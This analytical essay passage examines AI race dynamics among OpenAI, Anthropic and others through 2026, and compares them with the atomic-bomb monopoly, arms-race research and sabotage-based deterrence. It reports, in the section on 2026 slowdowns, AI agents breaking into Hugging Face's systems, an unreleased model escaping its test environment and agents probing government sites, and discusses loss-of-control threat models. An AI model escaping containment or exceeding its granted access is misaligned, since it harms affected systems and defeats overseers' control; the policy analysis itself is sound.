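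In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. OpenAI opened in December 2015. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world.

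Musk reasoned about DeepMind as Szilard had about Germany, but with much weaker evidence about his rival. He was guessing at the intentions of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. According to press reports, DeepMind had made Google promise not to use its technology for weapons.

By September 2017 the founders also feared each other. They were discussing a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, but they judged him by what he would be able to do, as governments judge each other. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

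These emails are good evidence that the fear was sincere, but Altman was asking for help from a very rich man who was already worried about Google, so he had reason to stress that danger. Each side in the lawsuit also chose which messages to publish. Court papers unsealed in January 2026 include a private journal in which Brockman asked himself in 2017 what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the journal out of context. Even if Brockman did want to be a billionaire, he could also have feared an AGI dictatorship.

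OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Fear explains this promise better than the pursuit of profit does. OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets this condition.

### Should a careful developer lead?

A group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those who care less about it.

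A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let *b* be the chance that the other companies' AI causes a catastrophe if the careful company stays out, *a* the chance that the careful company's own AI would cause one, and *s* the chance that it gets there first. Its arrival may also make the others hurry, which raises their risk by *h*. By entering, the careful company lowers the total risk if

*h* < *s* × (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *s*)

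Suppose the others have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if one of them wins, the careful company has a 10 per cent chance if it wins, and it wins a quarter of the time. Entering the race then lowers the overall risk as long as doing so raises the others' risk by less than 3.3 percentage points. If the careful company's chance is 18 per cent instead, the limit falls to 0.7 points.

Amodei's own version, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a "Race to the Top", in which he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. It does not depend on winning, and he denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To encourage copying, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Such copying would make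 *h* negative in the model. He also admits that the method works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which makes *h* larger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic gets others to join both the race to superintelligence and the race to better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best company's safety is inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

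Nobody has measured *h*, but one episode suggests that it can be positive. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from winning, yet ChatGPT made Google move faster. Google had built a chatbot by 2021 but had not released it to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company released a competing chatbot, Bard, within four months.

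Anyone can also make this argument. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. The three companies cannot all be the safest, but each can believe that it is, and this belief produces what Tan calls the saviour premium. Distrust of existing developers has so far helped create at least three new ones.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic's version of the argument. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.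 Six days after it appeared, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to advance faster.

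Anthropic's warnings could be sincere even though it is racing, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player who would much prefer mutual restraint still races. But a company that cared only about money could issue the same warnings as advertising, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that company from a sincere one.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. His reasoning follows the logic of the security dilemma, although a company worried about losing customers would have made the same decision.

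Amodei's second essay came out twelve days after the statement and defends the strategy the signatories reject. He concedes Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Several companies slowed down, or promised to, in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, except that no rule required anyone to slow down. The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing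 finished models, and it launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Fear of rivals gives a company a reason to hurry, but his two reasons for slowing down were both fears about the technology. He said that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage.

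Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Players in a stag hunt would behave this way, but a company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk has no effect if every player claims to be a dove.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites, and it said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But it was under pressure from lawmakers and short of computing power. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,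 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones. Pausing a large training run can free chips for customers, so the pause may have set OpenAI back less than it seemed.

In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company wanted better protection against theft and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that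 Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress still happens. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group expects to postpone those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

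Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses to competitors by delaying, and Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. The delay may therefore be a costly signal of Anthropic's restraint but do little to reduce the danger.

No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI proposed shared limits on the same day, 30 November, but announced no delay of its own. It had already paused twice, though, and a few days is too short a time to judge how rivals will respond. A company convinced that a few weeks would decide who controlled the world would hardly give up six without asking for anything in return, so Anthropic either does not expect the race to be that close or thinks its own haste would add a lot to the danger.

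### How would companies agree on a limit?

Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

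As a measure of progress they suggested perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss.

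OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's pretraining losses in November. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could therefore shift its effort into reinforcement learning, much as navies shifted to competing in cruisers after the Washington treaty limited battleships.

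Sharing these numbers lets the companies check each other, but also shows them how close they are to one another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes teams less careful. The companies still keep most of this information to themselves. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This kind of secrecy slows a race and also protects a commercial lead.

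### Fear, money and prestige

The companies now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's founders did in 2015. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect growth, whatever Amodei, the chief executive, fears. In September he blamed commercial incentives for a possible race to the bottom. Quartz noted that he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay, which it read partly as an attempt to position the company.

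Prestige is harder to measure. When asked in 2015 why he continued his research despite its dangers, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Scientists at Los Alamos had given Rotblat much the same reason.

AI companies can also have commercial reasons for restraint. They compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety. Amodei's September essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over such concerns, according to a New York Times report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down may be trying to keep its staff as well as to prevent a disaster.

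Fear of a rival's AGI probably explains why OpenAI was founded, and distrust of other developers helps explain why Anthropic and xAI were. It is much less clear that fear determines how fast the companies move now, because ordinary competition for customers and investors would produce most of the same behaviour. Even if a company would slow down once its rivals dropped out, that would not show that fear was driving it, since a company that wanted only market share might slow down too.

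Other evidence could better separate the motives. A company that fears what its rivals would do should use a secure lead to work on safety, while one that wants revenue should use it to develop new products. A frightened company should also worry less if the rival that is ahead is careful. OpenAI's charter makes that distinction, so it would be revealing if OpenAI stepped aside for a competitor, or refused to when the charter's condition for doing so was plainly met. Internal documents would also help, particularly records of decisions about release dates.

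Anthropic has begun to publish some relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company says it would expect these numbers to change if AI developers coordinated on a slower pace. If they do coordinate, and Anthropic still devotes the same share of its computing power to making models more capable, then fear of its rivals probably wasn't the reason that share was high.

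## Does winning such a race make the winner safe?

The United States built the atomic bomb first, and for four years no other country had one. This is the clearest case of a great power winning a race for a weapon its rivals could not match. Because the United States won, Americans never had to face a Soviet bomb without one of their own. But the monopoly gave them little control over Soviet policy, and it led Stalin to make a Soviet bomb an urgent priority.

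### A warning and a crash programme

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They wrote that even a much larger American stockpile "will not make us safe from sudden attack", because a rival that expected to be outgunned might be tempted to strike first. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder to negotiate. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

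Stalin's spies had already told him about the Manhattan Project, and a small Soviet project had been running since 1943. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway reports that after Hiroshima, Stalin told the project's leaders that the balance of power had been destroyed, and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. On 20 August 1945, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme.

Klaus Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence that June, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, so better security would have prolonged the lead but not made it permanent.

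### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic bombs and destroy them within three months, before controls were in place.

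Each proposal protected the country that made it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection and stopped Soviet research while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Stalin was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in any case, and his scientists had started their first reactor five days before the vote.

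The American lead made an agreement harder to reach because the United States would have had to give up an advantage, and its rival had a reason to catch up before negotiating.

### What did the monopoly achieve?

James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin ended the blockade the following May.

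The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and specialists had to assemble each one before use.

Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, for example. But it also made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to appear intimidated. The American monopoly may also have reassured Western Europeans, who were facing a much larger Soviet army. These benefits were real, but they gave the United States far less power over everyone else than people expect from a controlling technology.

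### Why did the United States not attack first?

The owner of a temporary monopoly has a reason to use it before it ends. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell more often argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control.

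American planners doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

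After the Soviet test, the policy paper NSC-68 (1950) rejected preventive war for similar practical reasons and added that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. In September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman later wrote that going to war prevents nothing and only destroys peace.

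The winner had four years to use its lead to make its position permanent. It held back because the lead was not large enough and because its leaders did not want to fight the war this would have required. A more decisive technology would make the lead large enough, but it would not remove leaders' reluctance to fight.

### Do arms races lead to war?

One case cannot show whether races usually end badly, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many disputes. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. It measured how quickly both sides had been increasing their military spending before each dispute, and found that disputes during arms races usually ended in war.

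Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the world wars separately, so two wars supplied many of his cases. His formula could also classify two countries as racing when only one was arming quickly. When Paul Diehl (1983) combined the overlapping cases and counted two countries as racing only if both had raised spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years, the effect became much smaller.

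| Study | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the debate in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. She noticed that some disputes that ended peacefully were followed within five years by others that led to war. After accounting for this, she found that arms races did make war between great powers more likely, though the connection weakened after 1945, when rivals had nuclear weapons.

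These studies all started from disputes, so they missed arms races in which no dispute occurred. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), whose study Katzke and Futerman cite as evidence that arms races can cause conflict, started from long-standing rivalries instead. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and more likely to go to war. In 2011 Rider, Findley and Diehl found that arms races were linked to war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry.

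Racing therefore seems to go with a higher risk of war, but how much higher depends heavily on how researchers count. Governments also arm because they expect a war, which may explain part of the link. These studies also do not show whether the country that pulled ahead became safer than the one that fell behind.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* came closer to answering that question and appeared to contradict each other. Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The state with more warheads achieved its main goals a little over half the time, compared with about 15 per cent for the state with fewer. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to force another state to give something up or change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded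 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for threats from other states.

The results differ partly because Kroenig included states that successfully defended what they had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Both could be right if a larger arsenal helps a state keep what it has but not take anything new. This would fit the American monopoly, which may have helped to protect West Berlin but could not free Czechoslovakia. Kroenig's result is fragile because he drew 52 observations from only 20 crises and counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. States also choose which crises to enter, so neither study shows what superiority would achieve in the crises they avoided.

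A country can win a crisis and still have been in danger. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba. But President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025).

### The Manhattan Trap

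Katzke and Futerman call the danger of repeating this with AI the Manhattan Trap. They assume, rather than try to prove, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other military. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. These two beliefs make racing look necessary, and Katzke and Futerman ask what else follows from them.

If both are true, a rival government has good reason to attack the leader's project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because even if it keeps rivals from stealing the leader's work and catching up, it may leave force as their only way to stop the project.

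The leading country must also keep control of what it builds. A system that could defeat every other country's forces could defeat its owner's too. The system would probably have to improve very quickly to give its owner a decisive lead, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones failed. Competition would take researchers away from that work when it mattered most.

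A system that obeyed its owner could still give a company, a project leader or a few security officials the means to overpower Congress, the courts and the army. Katzke and Futerman think this would endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect, particularly if the public learned of the project only after it had succeeded.

The three risks that Rendall and colleagues describe overlap with these, but not all of them depend on superintelligence being decisive. The first is that the country that starts a race may lose it. The second is war, which could come from misjudgement as well as a planned attack. A secret cyberattack, for example, could leave a government confident in forces that its enemy had already disabled. Falling behind might also tempt a country to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this. The third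 risk is losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that this could create a security dilemma between people and an AI system, in which each side might strike first to avoid being disabled by the other, even if both preferred to cooperate.

### Where could the argument fail?

The Manhattan Project avoided the first danger. Stalin knew about it, but he was fighting Germany alongside the United States and had no wish to attack his ally. A government may also start racing because it expects its rivals to grasp the stakes eventually, and it could finish before they do. This would be harder with superintelligence, since companies openly discuss their aims.

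Their game also understates the harm that advocates of racing fear from being left behind. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and being left behind 0. By the stag hunt rule, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But being left behind is only 1 point worse than mutual racing. If being left behind were worth −20, a state would have to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that mutual racing should be much worse as well, since it may end in war or an uncontrollable AI. The result depends on how much a state protects itself by racing a rival that is already racing.

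They concede that the danger of extinction might not stop a government. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, they build it. The calculation changes only if American restraint would make a Chinese project less likely.

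American elections and courts kept working during the atomic monopoly, but this offers limited reassurance about concentrated power. Soldiers and officials still had to carry out a president's orders and could refuse. AI that replaced them would remove that check whether the country had raced to build it or developed it slowly, so this is as much an argument against building such a system without safeguards as against racing.

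### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to resist any attempt at a monopoly. They argue that satellites could easily spot a giant American project and that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Katzke and Futerman see the risk of attack as a reason for an agreement, but Hendrycks and his colleagues want to use it as a deterrent. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

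A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt the training of the rival's AI model, much as the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. No government would try to dominate the others if it expected them to wreck its project first. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting the project would be impractical, since building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

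They want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements, not as a permanent peace.

A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. The American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, which were still wrong after the first test, support this objection.

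Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious moment to attack. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on both being ready to strike first. Each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

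Some of this criticism applies more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which a state could try without destroying every data centre. But sabotage deters a rival only if the rival notices it, and a rival that notices may retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence could only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips may eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

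Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first premise of the mutual sabotage proposal. Without that belief, a government would have much less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, giving no country a single opportunity to dominate. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States protects its infrastructure and keeps up in research. He admits that such a promise would be a weak signal on its own. Better protection, however, would make a country safer even if its rival broke the promise.

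### Would a rival really attack?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash have studied the danger of preventive attack separately from the MAIM proposal. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that could lead states to go to war over AGI, either to deny its advantages to a rival or to secure them for themselves.

A simple calculation shows why the first kind of attack is less attractive than it may seem. Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, *d* the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, and *L* the loss from being dominated. Let *r* be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *W* the loss from that war. Attacking then looks worthwhile if

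*s* × *d* × *L* > *r* × *W*

If a government considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, *L* and *W* cancel out. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the project has a 20 per cent chance of being decisive, the government should attack only if it puts the risk of nuclear war below 10 per cent. An attack that only delayed the project would be worth even less.

The historical record fits this reasoning. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state has launched a major attack on a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop it from advancing. In a 2025 article, Burdette and three colleagues listed six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably would not.

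Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that a rival would attack the leader. China might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, copy them, and then use AI more effectively. Bombing those companies would destroy work that China hoped to steal. But Mueller also thinks that a country that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. General Groves made the case for such an attack in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

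Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack into three types: protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which may be hard after a cyberattack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) emphasises resilience, so that the United States could avoid disaster however AI develops. The strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

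### Is losing worse?

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but thinks losing the race would be worse. An authoritarian government that built it first could use it to control its population and impose its rule on other countries, perhaps permanently. He also thinks a large lead would improve safety, because the leading country could give up part of that lead to make its AI systems safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

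The history of the atomic bomb partly supports him. Americans were probably safer with their own monopoly than they would have been with a Soviet one, so his argument is hard to answer if the only choices are winning and losing. But both sides could also hold off on building the technology for now, and winning could be better than losing but still worse than waiting.

His plan also needs a lead of the right size. A narrow lead leaves no time to slow down for safety, while a wide one gives rivals more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. With the Baruch Plan, the United States tried to negotiate from a position of strength, with a smaller lead, and Stalin chose to catch up instead.

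A government also has to be willing to use its lead to improve safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, who said that a chance above three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would have been too high. A winner that got ahead by taking such risks may lose control before it can slow down.

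### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the same collection as Mueller. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast development could shorten the equivalent period for AI, provided governments and companies could observe one another's progress. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a threat, making misunderstandings less likely.

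Kreps does not assume that countries will reveal everything, but she thinks published test results, the amount of computing power in use and other visible signs might be enough. She acknowledges that this too involves a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it.

Her example supports openness more than speed. Satellites and missile forces that could survive an attack eventually made the nuclear standoff more stable. Finishing the race for the bomb had not made it more stable, and the most dangerous crisis came 13 years after both sides had the weapon. A fast race would also leave less time to agree on what to reveal and how to check it.

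Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous. By 2025, companies that had once held back finished models for many months were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects competition between governments to have similar effects with higher stakes. Kreps's argument could still hold for a fast race in which rivals agreed to share information and keep their safeguards, but that would require much of the cooperation that racing makes difficult.
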